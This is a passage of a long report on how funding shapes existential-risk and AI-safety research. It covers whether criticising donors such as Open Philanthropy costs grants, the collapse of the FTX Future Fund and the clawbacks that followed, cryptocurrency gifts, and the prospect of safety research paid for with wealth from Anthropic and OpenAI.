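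## Whether disagreement costs researchers grants or jobs

A researcher at a grant-funded non-profit who offends a donor could lose a salary as well as a project. Critics of the donors think this keeps people quiet. Defenders reply that researchers in the field argue with each other constantly, in public and at length. Both could be right, since researchers may argue freely about AI forecasts and still avoid telling the main funder that its whole approach is mistaken.

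### Twenty-eight drafts

Cremer and Kemp released *Democratising Risk* in December 2021, in its 28th version. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of whom the pair had sought out as likely sceptics. In an account posted with the paper, Cremer called it the most emotionally draining thing the pair had ever written and said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. People had disagreed with them over whether to publish it, and over whether effective-altruist funders would turn against them and their institutions.

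Some of those who disputed the paper's claims also tried to stop its publication. By Cremer's account, they did so largely because they feared offending major funders who held the views it criticised. These critics, often senior scholars, said in private that criticising the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," Cremer wrote, but she thought that a field where people had such fears was not free either way.

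Many other effective altruists judged the paper on its arguments and helped improve it. Some agreed with it but asked her not to name them.

Cremer did not name the scholars, so outsiders cannot check what they did. One reader asked what "tried to prevent" meant in practice, whether the threat to funding was real, and whether any of the criticised authors had retaliated. Cremer and Kemp replied by defending the paper's scope and evidence but did not answer those questions.

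Funders responded within the same discussion. One grantmaker promised that such criticism would not be "a black mark" in any funding decision they made. Another wrote that whoever had warned the pair "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which makes smaller grants, offered to pay for critiques. These replies are good evidence that the funders did not want the paper suppressed, but weaker evidence about later grants, because a funder who held a grudge would be unlikely to say so.

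### Silence without a threat

Fear of a penalty can keep people quiet even if no one would ever impose it. This chilling effect can arise when a donor is so important that even a small risk of annoying it outweighs what a critic gains by speaking.

Critics usually gain very little from a blog post, so even a small risk of losing income can outweigh the benefit. In *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, Ozzie asks whether an employee's honest criticism of management is worth a roughly 3% chance of resentment. If that resentment cost a researcher two years' pay, the expected loss would be about three weeks' pay. In *Why People Use Burner Accounts*, an anonymous employee of an Open Philanthropy grantee imagined a 1–20% chance that the funder kept a blacklist. On the same assumption about lost pay, a 20% chance would mean an expected loss of about 21 weeks' pay.

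Researchers' guesses about whether they would lose grants or jobs for disagreeing are hard to correct. If everyone who is afraid stays silent, funders can't show that they would have tolerated the disagreement. Even if a few people speak out and keep their jobs, the rest may assume that those people had a secure post or powerful friends.

Levine (2018), writing for Open Philanthropy in *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly*, said that potential grantees often feared criticism could jeopardise their funding, and that "by default, we do not get much pushback". Programme officers were therefore supposed to ask people what they would say if they were complaining about Open Philanthropy by the water cooler. They also had to be careful with casual suggestions, because grantees occasionally changed their plans to follow them despite having good reason to think them bad ideas. Levine's account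 is better evidence than most of what the critics offer, since a funder has no obvious motive to exaggerate how much its grantees fear it. However, it covers all of Open Philanthropy's causes, not existential risk in particular.

Funders may also misjudge how freely people speak. A critic replying to Ozzie pointed out that grantmakers mostly work with people who agree with them and feel safe enough to object to details, so they may conclude that everybody feels safe. The critic had spoken to many people who found longtermism implausible but thought it unwise to say so.

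### The anonymous critics

In January 2023 a group calling itself ConcernedEAs published *Doing EA Better*, a long critique of effective altruism. The members wrote that they were "anonymous for a reason", citing the risk to their careers and future funding. They intended to stay anonymous until the movement sent "costly signals" that public criticism was safe.

In the extract *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, they argued that the movement welcomes "shallow" criticism, such as a proposal to rate some charity programme 12% higher, but resists "deep" criticism of its basic methods or prominent figures. They believed that funders who promised tolerance were sincere, but didn't trust the promise, because they saw few deep critics among grant recipients and because grantmakers seemed to have similar backgrounds and close social ties to leading researchers. They also said they had repeatedly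 seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because its authors were not "value-aligned" enough. They cited Cremer and Kemp's experience as well, and said the dispute had caused serious conflict within Kemp's Cambridge centre for much of 2021.

None of this is a case of a funder refusing someone a grant for criticising it. The shortage of deep critics among grantees could be because funders reject them, their proposals are poor, or they don't apply. If fear keeps them from applying, the resulting shortage gives other critics more reason to be afraid of applying.

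Anonymous critics also make mistakes, and it is hard to hold them accountable. *Why People Use Burner Accounts* alleged that Open Philanthropy had bailed out a conference after it ran into debt. The organiser replied that funders had approved its three grants on 28 February, 5 July and 18 July 2022, before the event began on 4 August. The author retracted the claim. *Against anonymous hit pieces*, a response to an unsigned series on AI-safety organisations, appeals to the right to face one's accuser and warns that anonymous attacks are easy to abuse. These concerns are fair, but if readers listened only to named critics, they would hear mostly from people with little to lose. Ozzie suspected that the people who could offer the best criticism generally kept quiet.

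Another forum user noticed that people had posted few specific criticisms of Open Philanthropy, and started a public thread to collect them. The user complained that Open Philanthropy's large grants for AI alignment went to organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that a close connection to its staff seemed almost necessary to get one. One reader objected that the user had listed only some of the organisations. Another explained that people who care about AI safety tend to move to Berkeley because their colleagues are already there, and end up at the same parties as the grantmakers. The complaint was about favouritism, which can leave a critic without a grant even if nobody minds the criticism.

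### What surveys have asked

Two fairly large surveys covered related topics but did not include a direct question about whether researchers lose grants or jobs for disagreeing. Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,312 effective altruists in December 2022, just after FTX collapsed. Moss and Sleegers report in *FTX community response survey results* that 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leadership, but that large majorities trusted Open Philanthropy. In a follow-up with 398 respondents a year later, *Updates on community health survey results*, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers found slightly less trust in Open Philanthropy. Some respondents named centralised funding or groupthink among their reasons for dissatisfaction.

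Neither report includes a question about whether people kept quiet for fear of losing money or work. Trust in a funder is a poor substitute measure, because a researcher can think a funder competent and honest and still not want to annoy it. The surveys will also have missed many people who had already left.

The surveys about reluctance to speak were tiny. Vasco Grilo, a researcher at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), ran a poll called *How much pressure do you feel against externally expressing views* in early 2024 and got 12 answers, including his own. Five people reported "extreme pressure" not to contradict their employer, but three of them worked outside effective altruism, including a British civil servant and a retailer's call-centre worker, and the other two named no employer. The three people who named an effective-altruist organisation reported mild pressure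 or none. Another form, described in *This is why people are reluctant to write on the EA Forum*, drew 20 responses in four days, but it was about posting on that forum rather than funders.

AI-safety staff may eventually provide better data. *Research Request: "Prestige Tax"* asked junior and mid-level staff at organisations such as METR and Redwood Research what they withheld and why. AIWI, which surveys people inside AI companies, asks about barriers to raising concerns. Neither project appears to have published results on fear of donors.

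### The cases on record

The best-documented dispute concerns animal welfare, but it happened at an organisation that also studies existential risk. Open Philanthropy asked Saulius Šimčikas, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, and several others for their opinion of a grant for work on wild animals. In his email, he recommended the grant but wrote that he didn't think effective altruists should fund many researchers on the subject. In the discussion *Can you assure me that Rethink’s researchers are independent?*, he said that Rethink Priorities asked him to resign and cited this email as one reason, because Open Philanthropy was a main funder of its wild-animal work.

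He later corrected his account, saying that he had already given three months' notice and thought he had to leave early mainly because a colleague no longer wanted to work with him. Marcus Davis, the organisation's co-chief executive, pointed to this correction and wrote that neither the email nor their disagreement over wild-animal work was the reason for the resignation. Rethink Priorities had also let him finish several sceptical articles about wild-animal welfare during working hours, though it would not publish them as its own.

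Davis did confirm a policy that researchers were supposed to tell management before sending a funder anything implying that it should cut a department's money. He defended this as a way to stop funders from mistaking one person's view for the organisation's. Šimčikas objected that nobody would have minded if he had praised the subject, and said that under such a rule he might have ignored Open Philanthropy's email. If five researchers favour a subject and five don't, but three of the doubters decide that replying isn't worth the trouble, 71% of the replies the funder receives will be favourable instead of 50%.

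Open Philanthropy had asked for his honest opinion and later told him it had helped. The pressure he described came from his employer, which got about 47% of its 2023 income from one client. Management said that no client could veto publication and that it always turned away anyone who only wanted their own beliefs confirmed. Still, a donor's size can affect what a grantee tells it, even when the donor would much rather hear the truth.

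Several critics have done well. Grilo publicly disputed the case his institute, ALLFED, made for preparing for famine after a nuclear war, and ALLFED renewed his contract. The blogger who writes Ineffective Altruism, which is critical of the movement, replied to Ozzie that effective altruists regularly invited him to speak and were more open to criticism than many other communities he belonged to. He added that he had sometimes been frightened and couldn't be sure he would never be punished. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute millions of dollars after the institute's forecasters had challenged Open Philanthropy's view of AI.

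Lightcone, which lost its funding when Good Ventures withdrew in 2024, comes closest to being an example of disagreement costing a grant. A donor who stops supporting a community he dislikes isn't punishing a researcher for a finding, but that distinction might not reassure a researcher deciding what to say in public.

No public evidence confirms that Coefficient Giving, under either of its names, has ever refused or ended a researcher's grant as punishment for disagreement. This is only weak evidence in its favour, because refusals are private and a funder can nearly always give another reason for one. If it had punished five critics, and each had an independent 5% chance of being able to prove it, there would be a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none could. Given no proven case, someone who initially thought five punishments and none equally likely should raise their estimate of the chance of none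 from 50% to about 56%.

### Who gets in

A field can end up with few critics even if nobody punishes them, because the people who run its donor-funded fellowships and courses naturally prefer applicants who find the problem important. Even a mild preference adds up over several stages. Suppose a newcomer has to get a fellowship, then a job, then a first grant. If people with the usual views have a 30% chance at each stage and dissenters of equal ability have 24%, then 2.7% of the first group get all three, compared with 1.4% of the second.

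Selectors may not notice that they prefer people who agree with them. *Why People Use Burner Accounts* reports that Open Philanthropy turned down a friend of the author for an undergraduate scholarship for not being "truth-seeking" enough. This account is second-hand, and the grantmaker may have been right. But that judgement is hard to separate from disagreement, because people who reject an argument that selectors find convincing often seem to them not to be thinking clearly.

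Career advice influences people before they apply for a grant or job. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020) includes a complaint that effective altruism recognised "like 10 legitimate career paths" when there were dozens. 80,000 Hours chose to publish this criticism of itself, but it had offered the contributors anonymity. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt complains that the 80,000 Hours job board sends people who are worried about AI to the companies building it. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings he had flagged but, he says, changed little else.

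Researchers, grantmakers and AI companies' staff also belong to overlapping professional networks. Snyder-Beattie moved from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to a funder that supported it, and Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic. In July 2022, Redwood Research ran a shared office in Berkeley that had no application form and hosted staff from Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and several organisations that Open Philanthropy funded.

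Because these employers are so close, one employer's opinion matters to the others. If five employers judge a candidate independently and each has a 30% chance of making an offer, the candidate has an 83% chance of at least one. If all five rely on the same former manager's reference, the chance could be as low as 30%. A junior researcher at a non-profit who might later want a job at an AI company therefore has a reason to be polite about that company, whatever the donor thinks. Employers have a good reason to ask around, because a colleague who has seen someone's work knows things that aren't on a CV. ConcernedEAs wanted employers to stop requiring previous involvement in effective altruism and to deliberately hire some people with unorthodox views.

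### Telling fear from fact

Funders could start by publishing refusals, with reasons, when the applicant agrees. Ozzie notes that funders in this field very rarely criticise an organisation in public, and mostly show a low opinion of it by not funding it. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from a bare refusal, since Open Philanthropy turned down most of what it considered, for all sorts of reasons. If the reasons were published, outsiders could at least see whether critics received vague objections to their character more often than other applicants. Many applicants would probably not agree, though, because a published refusal could hurt their chances elsewhere.

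A funder could also let an outsider compare how often critics and non-critics win grants. If 30% of non-critics and 20% of critics succeeded, the outsider would need about 290 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and existential-risk research may not have that many public critics. About 60 in each group would be enough if only 10% of critics succeeded. The critics might also have written worse proposals, so reviewers who didn't know the applicants' names would have to score every proposal for quality.

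Confidential surveys are easier, and other foundations already use them. Ford Foundation says in *Closing the feedback loop* that it needs anonymous channels to get candid opinions from grantees, and an outside body surveys them for it every two years. GiveWell (2025) sent its first anonymous survey to 55 people it had dealt with during grant investigations, and repeated the survey in 2025. Open Philanthropy had an anonymous grantee survey by 2018, but a survey of grantees leaves out rejected applicants. Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Grantee and Applicant Perception Report (2025)* (2026) covers applicants as well.

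In a field this small, respondents may doubt that any survey is anonymous. Pollsters can address this by having each person secretly toss a coin, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" then incriminates nobody, but the pollster can still estimate the share of people whose truthful answer is "yes". Suppose 65% say that in the past year they withheld a criticism for fear of losing funding. About 50 points of that come from the coin, so the estimated true share is (0.65 − 0.50) × 2, or 30%. With 200 respondents, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way.

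Someone independent of the donors would have to run the survey. Rethink Priorities has the most experience surveying effective altruists, but Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024* (2024) records a $2.1 million grant that helped pay for the group's work, including its surveys.

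## The FTX Future Fund and other cryptocurrency money

Researchers can also lose a grant because the donor runs out of money. In November 2022, everyone still waiting for a payment from the FTX Future Fund lost it, whatever they had said or kept quiet about. Some grantees who had already received their money later had to return it.

### From launch to resignation

The fund opened at the end of February 2022 as the part of Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation concerned with humanity's long-term future. The FTX Future Fund (2022) announced at its launch that it planned to give at least $100 million that year and thought it could give up to $1 billion. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, with large contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, his senior colleagues at FTX and his trading firm, Alameda Research. Nick Beckstead, previously a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy,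 ran the fund with William MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit joined them later.

They wanted to find out whether a handful of people could give away very large sums quickly. By June the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, by three routes:

| Who chose the project | Grants | Amount | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
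| The fund's own staff | 25 | $73M | 56% |
| Regrantors | 168 | $31M | 24% |
| Staff, from an open call for applications | 69 | $26M | 20% |

The regrantors were more than 100 part-time grantmakers from outside the fund, with budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. According to the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022), they found projects themselves, and the staff screened their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. The staff usually answered within 72 hours, while Open Philanthropy normally took a month or more. One regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student with an offer from a law firm. The fund took less than 24 hours to approve money for Leach to work on biosecurity instead.

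The fund called its approach highly decentralised, but this was much truer of the number of grants than of the money. Staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, themselves, so perhaps $6 million of the $132 million depended on the regrantors' own judgement. Staff did not plan to publish the regrantors' names, so outsiders couldn't tell who had chosen which grants.

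The Future Fund was a second large donor to the field, and it brought new methods. Its open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and it accepted 4% of them. Staff had hoped to find founders from outside the field, but most of the applications that interested them came from effective altruists or people already working on the same subjects.

Most of the money did not go to research on extinction. Projects to strengthen effective altruism received the largest share, $34 million. Biological risks and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million and AI received $20 million, together 38% of the total. Another $15 million went to Longview Philanthropy for its own grantmaking, so some of the money given away by this apparently separate funder came from Bankman-Fried's fortune.

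### The promises fail

By September the fund's total had reached about $160 million, some of it promised but not yet paid. In early November FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the company could not pay them because it had let Alameda use billions of dollars of their money. The fund's five staff members resigned on 10 November, as Fortune (2022) reported, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

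In their resignation letter, the staff wrote that they could no longer process grants and that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". They did not say how many, or how much money was involved. A grantee with a binding agreement could join the queue of creditors, but that did not help with immediate expenses such as rent.

### When a bankrupt donor wants its money back

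Grantees who had been paid faced a different danger, clawback. This is a legal demand by a bankrupt estate that recipients return money paid out before the bankruptcy, so that creditors can share it. Under American law the main questions are these:

1. *When did the money move?* The estate can most easily challenge payments from the last 90 days, which for FTX meant from about mid-August 2022. It can challenge certain other transfers going back two years, and some state laws allow longer.
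2. *What was wrong with the transfer?* For the older payments, the estate has to show that the donor meant to cheat its creditors, or that it was insolvent and got too little in return.
3. *Did the recipient act in good faith and give value?* A recipient who did both has a defence. Good faith alone isn't enough.

Charities have most trouble with the last question. Someone who innocently sold FTX $50,000 worth of computers could keep the payment, because FTX got the computers. A research group that innocently received $50,000 to study pandemics may have done excellent work, but it gave FTX nothing that creditors could sell. (A researcher whom the group paid is much safer, having given labour in exchange for a salary.)

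In 1998, Congress protected many charitable gifts from clawback, but only gifts by individuals who did not intend to defraud creditors. In an online discussion of Lightcone's case, Habryka argued that bankruptcy law was "kind of broken" and that small changes would help. Another participant replied that a charity had at least got some of its work done with the money, while the victims had got nothing. If the law protected recent gifts too generously, the owner of a failing company could also send its remaining cash to favourite causes instead of to its creditors.

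Cost protected the smallest grantees. With lawyers charging around $2,000 an hour, the estate would have used up a $20,000 grant in ten hours.

### Who paid, and how much

Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities with the most to lose, was the legal home of about a dozen projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Longview. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* records that the two charities paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. All of the money came either from the original FTX funds or from donors who knew and agreed that it would go to the settlement. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, also went through settlement proceedings and returned all its FTX funds.

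The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million from FTX. In October 2023, FTX's new managers asked the bankruptcy court to help them find out about those payments, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

Lightcone's case is the best documented, because Habryka described it as it happened. Lightcone received about $4 million in grants during 2022 and had spent nearly all of it, mostly on shared offices and LessWrong, by the time FTX failed. Habryka says he asked Open Philanthropy for money to return to FTX's creditors, and it declined. He offered the estate about $700,000, or 17.5% of the grants. The estate rejected the offer and sued.

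According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, the organisation eventually returned about half of what it had received and spent another 15% on lawyers. On $4 million of grants, that would be $2.6 million, and Lightcone no longer had the grant money. Jaan Tallinn and an associated fund supplied $1.7 million towards the settlement as an advance, so FTX's bankruptcy left Lightcone in debt to another donor. Tallinn would pay only half of any later grant that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Lightcone until the withheld halves added up to $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million of recommended grants.

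*The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the estate had until November 2024 to sue grantees. Anyone it had not sued by then should be safe in the United States, unless they had signed an agreement extending the deadline. Other countries' laws may allow more time. One grantee in New Zealand was still waiting for a six-year limit to pass, though he thought the risk was mostly hypothetical.

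By 2026 the estate was pursuing much larger targets. CoinDesk's *FTX estate sets next creditor payout date* (2026) describes a $1 billion clawback suit against Genesis Digital Assets, a bitcoin-mining company, and another payment to creditors due on 31 March. FTX's former law firm and an auditor agreed to pay customers $66 million, according to The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million*. The estate had by then returned more than $5 billion.

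McGrath (2025) reported that customers could receive the full dollar value of their accounts and still feel robbed, because the estate valued their cryptocurrency at November 2022 prices. Bitcoin was worth about $17,000 then and more than five times as much in early 2025. Even a grantee who returned their whole grant could not have made up that loss.

### How far the damage spread

Other funders offered emergency money within weeks. Nonlinear, a small non-profit, invited Future Fund grantees to apply for up to $10,000 each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund directed applicants to its existing scheme for fast grants, which had about $4 million. Open Philanthropy asked to hear from people in its own areas who had never received their promised money, and from those who wanted to set FTX money aside for FTX's victims. It warned the second group not to assume that it would replace what they gave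 back. This emergency funding was far less certain than the original promises, and applicants had to persuade new funders that their projects were worth paying for.

After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments and then set a higher bar for grants, which affected even researchers who had never dealt with FTX. Suppose a field has 100 applicants and enough money to fund 40 of them. A new donor doubles the money, and 50 people leave other jobs to join the field. If the donor then withdraws, 150 people compete for 40 grants, and an applicant's chance is 27%, down from 40% before the donor arrived. Some people did quit their jobs in 2022 to start AI-safety organisations, though nobody seems to have counted them. FTX was not the only cause of the higher bar, because Open Philanthropy's assets had also shrunk with that year's stock market.

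Lightcone cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million. Effective Ventures survived its settlement but decided to spin off its projects and close. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Zach Robinson, who took over the American charity in January 2023, writes that the organisation had grown much faster than its management. In mid-2022 it had one in-house lawyer, who had just started. Every board member in both countries has since left, for reasons that included burnout, disagreements and having to recuse themselves from any decision about FTX. Robinson thinks many of the reforms would have been wise even without the collapse, so the effects of the collapse are hard to separate from those of earlier neglect.

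FTX's collapse apparently did not turn effective altruists against their remaining big donor. Most of those whom Rethink Priorities surveyed that December still trusted Open Philanthropy, though many had lost trust in the movement's leaders.

### Had the money kept people quiet?

Several people had known for years that some of Bankman-Fried's early colleagues distrusted him. In 2018 much of Alameda's staff left at once. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends among them, later alleged that they had complained of extreme risks, poor financial controls and a failure to keep investors' money separate from the firm's own. In the discussion under the resignation letter, one former employee called Vaughan's summary inaccurate and denied there was any "elaborate conspiracy". Another, who had clashed badly with Bankman-Fried, remembered telling at least a handful of people that he belonged in jail, but thought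 they had taken it as exaggeration.

That second employee had also heard that colleagues had taken their concerns to leaders of effective altruism. In March 2023 Time magazine reported that people had warned several leaders, including MacAskill, years before the collapse. The warnings were about dishonesty and recklessness, but the former colleagues did not claim to have foreseen a fraud of this kind.

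Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the criminal fraud. Halperin (2023) confirmed this account of Mintz's findings and added that the three colleagues of Bankman-Fried who pleaded guilty had testified that only they and he knew.

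That is good evidence against the most serious accusation, but it doesn't show whether people should have been more suspicious, or whether they would have spoken up if Bankman-Fried had been poorer. Effective Ventures acknowledged that knowledge of crime wasn't the only concern, but it published no further details because they might have exposed confidential sources and given up legal protections. Beckstead and MacAskill were trustees of Effective Ventures while they ran the Future Fund, so the people best placed to question Bankman-Fried were also responsible for giving away his money.

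Habryka's behaviour shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of money. Sources who seemed afraid of retribution, and who asked him not to name them, had told him that Bankman-Fried was vindictive and lied more than most people. He warned people he worked with, told others that promoting Bankman-Fried was a mistake, and then accepted a grant. He reasoned that taking FTX's money left more of other funders' money for good projects, and he expected more freedom from FTX than from Open Philanthropy. He later attributed his public silence to limited energy and tense relations with the people promoting Bankman-Fried. The grant was another obvious reason to keep quiet, and he may not have recognised its influence, since people are poor judges of their own motives, but he had been willing to criticise Bankman-Fried in private.

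The timing also suggests that money was not the whole explanation. The Alameda staff left almost four years before the Future Fund opened, at a time when few researchers had anything to gain from Bankman-Fried. Fear of a powerful, vindictive man could have kept witnesses silent even without any grants. Missing the fraud also doesn't prove that money influenced anyone's judgement. The venture-capital firm Sequoia had every financial reason to look closely, and it still lost more than $200 million on FTX. But unlike the researchers, Sequoia's partners had not spent years in the same small community as Bankman-Fried's former colleagues.

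Dependence probably did the most harm by making people less likely to pass on warnings. If four people each hear a rumour and each independently has a 50% chance of repeating it publicly, there is a 94% chance that at least one will. If hoping for a grant lowers each person's chance to 20%, the chance that at least one repeats it falls to 59%, even if no one decides to protect the donor.

After FTX collapsed, the threat of clawback kept people quiet. On legal advice, Effective Ventures temporarily restricted what its staff and board could say to outsiders, and Robinson accepts that silence from people with private information made it harder for others to learn what had happened. Habryka's prospective lawyers told him not to reply to the FTX estate, and he later thought he had been wrong to follow their advice.

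### Gifts that change in value

A cryptocurrency grant can fall short even when the donor is honest. Suppose a donor promises a research group 500 tokens a year for three years, when each token is worth $2,000. The group hires ten people at $100,000 each and raises their pay by 4% a year.

| Year | Price of a token | Value of the grant | Cost of ten salaries | Full salaries the grant covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
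| 1 | $2,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 10 |
| 2 | $800 | $400,000 | $1,040,000 | 3 |
| 3 | $1,000 | $500,000 | $1,081,600 | 4 |

The donor has delivered every token, but the group has received $1.9 million towards a wage bill of $3.1 million. A rise in the token's price would have given the group a windfall, but that doesn't balance the risk of a fall, because the group can hire an eleventh researcher whenever it likes but may never get back the seven it dismissed.

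Falls this steep are common in cryptocurrency. Tallinn, whose wealth comes partly from it, promised to give at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in each year from 2021 to 2024. At the January 2022 price of about $3,700, the minimum would have been $74 million. By June the price had briefly fallen below $1,000, which brought the minimum to just under $20 million, and Tallinn gave somewhat more than that. Tying his promise to the year's lowest price meant he could keep it through a crash, but his grantees could not have known in January how much to plan for.

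The largest cryptocurrency gift in the field went to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns and makes grants on risks from AI and other technologies. The makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent Vitalik Buterin half of all its tokens without being asked. In May 2021 he gave about a tenth of them to a Covid relief fund in India. He then destroyed 90% of the rest, worth about $6.7 billion at the quoted price, and kept the other 10% for a charity with a longer-term outlook, which turned out to be the institute. At the same price, the institute's share was worth about $740 million.

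Nobody could have sold so many tokens at that price, because large sales push the price down. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million when it arrived. Buterin later said the institute eventually raised roughly $500 million, about two-thirds of the tokens' face value and far more than he had expected. The Indian fund, which received its tokens just before a sharp fall in the price, raised less than half of their face value.

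Even so, Buterin's gift left the institute more independent than a promise of annual grants would have. He gave it all at once and without conditions, so the institute could sell the tokens and plan many years ahead. When Buterin later objected to its growing emphasis on political campaigning, he had no future payments to withhold.

### Fraud, cryptocurrency or one donor

Grantees can reduce their exposure to fraud by investigating donors more carefully, but fraud is not the only risk. Effective Ventures now checks the background of anyone who gives more than a set amount. Such checks are worth doing, and might have alerted more trustees to the 2018 complaints. They would probably not have uncovered a secret that only four people knew, and they could not have prevented MacArthur's departure from nuclear policy or Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024, when honest donors stopped paying. An estate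 can also sometimes claw back gifts made by a donor who was insolvent but committed no fraud.

Cryptocurrency made the collapse faster, since much of Bankman-Fried's apparent wealth consisted of tokens that few people would buy once they doubted him. But grantees who received cryptocurrency from Buterin or Tallinn did well if they sold it promptly. The Future Fund, by contrast, had mostly promised dollars. A promise in dollars protects a grantee against ordinary price changes, but not against the collapse of the fortune behind it. (A fortune in shares of a single company carries some of the same risk.)

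Reliance on one donor best explains why some organisations suffered much more than others. If an institute that spends $1 million a year got 10% of its budget from a donor that failed, it has to replace $100,000 of next year's income and may have to return $100,000 of last year's. If the donor supplied 60%, the two sums total $1.2 million, more than the institute's annual budget.

The obvious protection against dependence on one donor is to have a second, and in 2022 the second was FTX. Organisations expanded to match the new funding. FTX encouraged Lightcone to grow aggressively, and Lightcone bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it as a conference centre, although FTX never paid for the project directly. A new donor makes a field safer only if institutes could survive that donor's departure, and they can't if they commit all the new money to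 salaries and buildings.

Habryka had expected the hotel to lose about $1 million a year, but bookings were so strong that by late 2024 he projected it would break even in 2025. That income came from dozens of customers, and the hotel could survive losing any one of them. Savings can also help if they come from a source other than the donor. An institute that had saved its Future Fund grant could still have lost the money when the estate's lawyers asked for it back.

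## Safety research paid for with the wealth of AI companies

Many AI-safety researchers may soon depend on fortunes made at the companies whose products they examine, whereas few of Bankman-Fried's grantees had any reason to study the cryptocurrency exchange that made him rich. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* values the company at $1.5 trillion. Its founders and some other employees have promised to give shares to charity. Some of that money will probably pay people to judge how dangerous Anthropic's models are.

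### The promises

All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. In March 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* cited a Forbes estimate that each owned roughly 1.8% of the company, which made the seven pledges worth $37.8 billion at the time. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the same stakes would make the pledges worth about $151 billion (7 × 1.8% × 80% × $1.5 trillion). The true figure is probably lower, because the founders' percentages shrink each time the company issues new shares.

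Anthropic made its own commitment in October. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), 5% of the company's shares will go to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline. If the board did so after one such rise, the fund would own 7% of a company worth 50% more, so its value would slightly more than double (1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1). The fund's value would therefore depend even more on Anthropic's success than the value of ordinary shares does.

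Safety researchers outside Anthropic may receive little of this money. Anthropic does most of its safety research in-house, and it suggests that the fund might make large donations to non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic is especially interested in workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has a larger stake. In spring 2026 its 25.8% of the company was worth about $220 billion. The $250 million it might spend on AI safety in 2026 is about 0.11% of that, so the foundation could increase its safety budget tenfold and still spend slightly more than 1% of its stake a year.

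| Owner | Stake | Approximate value | Who controls the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their holdings | $151 billion | The founders, until they donate them |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic | $75 billion | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | 25.8% of OpenAI | $220 billion | The foundation, which also controls OpenAI |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's non-profit | Undisclosed | Billions | A non-profit the couple have not named |

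Nobody can force the founders to keep their pledges. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy, though he expected those at Anthropic to follow through eventually. The company has at least recorded its own giving in its accounts. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that it showed prospective investors a non-cash charitable expense before the listing.

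### What Moskovitz and Tuna own

Dustin Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. He and Cari Tuna moved their stake to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, according to a New York Times report that Jacobine (2026) reproduces in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit.

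Kevin Bass may be right that Moskovitz's foundation owns part of Anthropic. Good Ventures is the obvious candidate, but the tax filings in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* don't show whether it holds the shares. The filings run only to June 2024, when the foundation had assets of $7.94 billion, and the couple transferred the shares some months later.

The size of the stake also matters. At the listing price, each 0.1% of Anthropic is worth $1.5 billion, so a 0.5% stake would be worth $7.5 billion, nearly as much as all of Good Ventures' assets in June 2024. If Good Ventures held such a stake and its other assets had not changed since then, about half its wealth would depend on one AI company.

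Giving the shares away removed the couple's private reason to want a high price, but the non-profit still has more to spend if Anthropic does well. Moskovitz told the Times that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", which doesn't sound like someone protecting an investment. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Moskovitz's statement fits badly with that explanation, and Coefficient could have had many other reasons to refuse.

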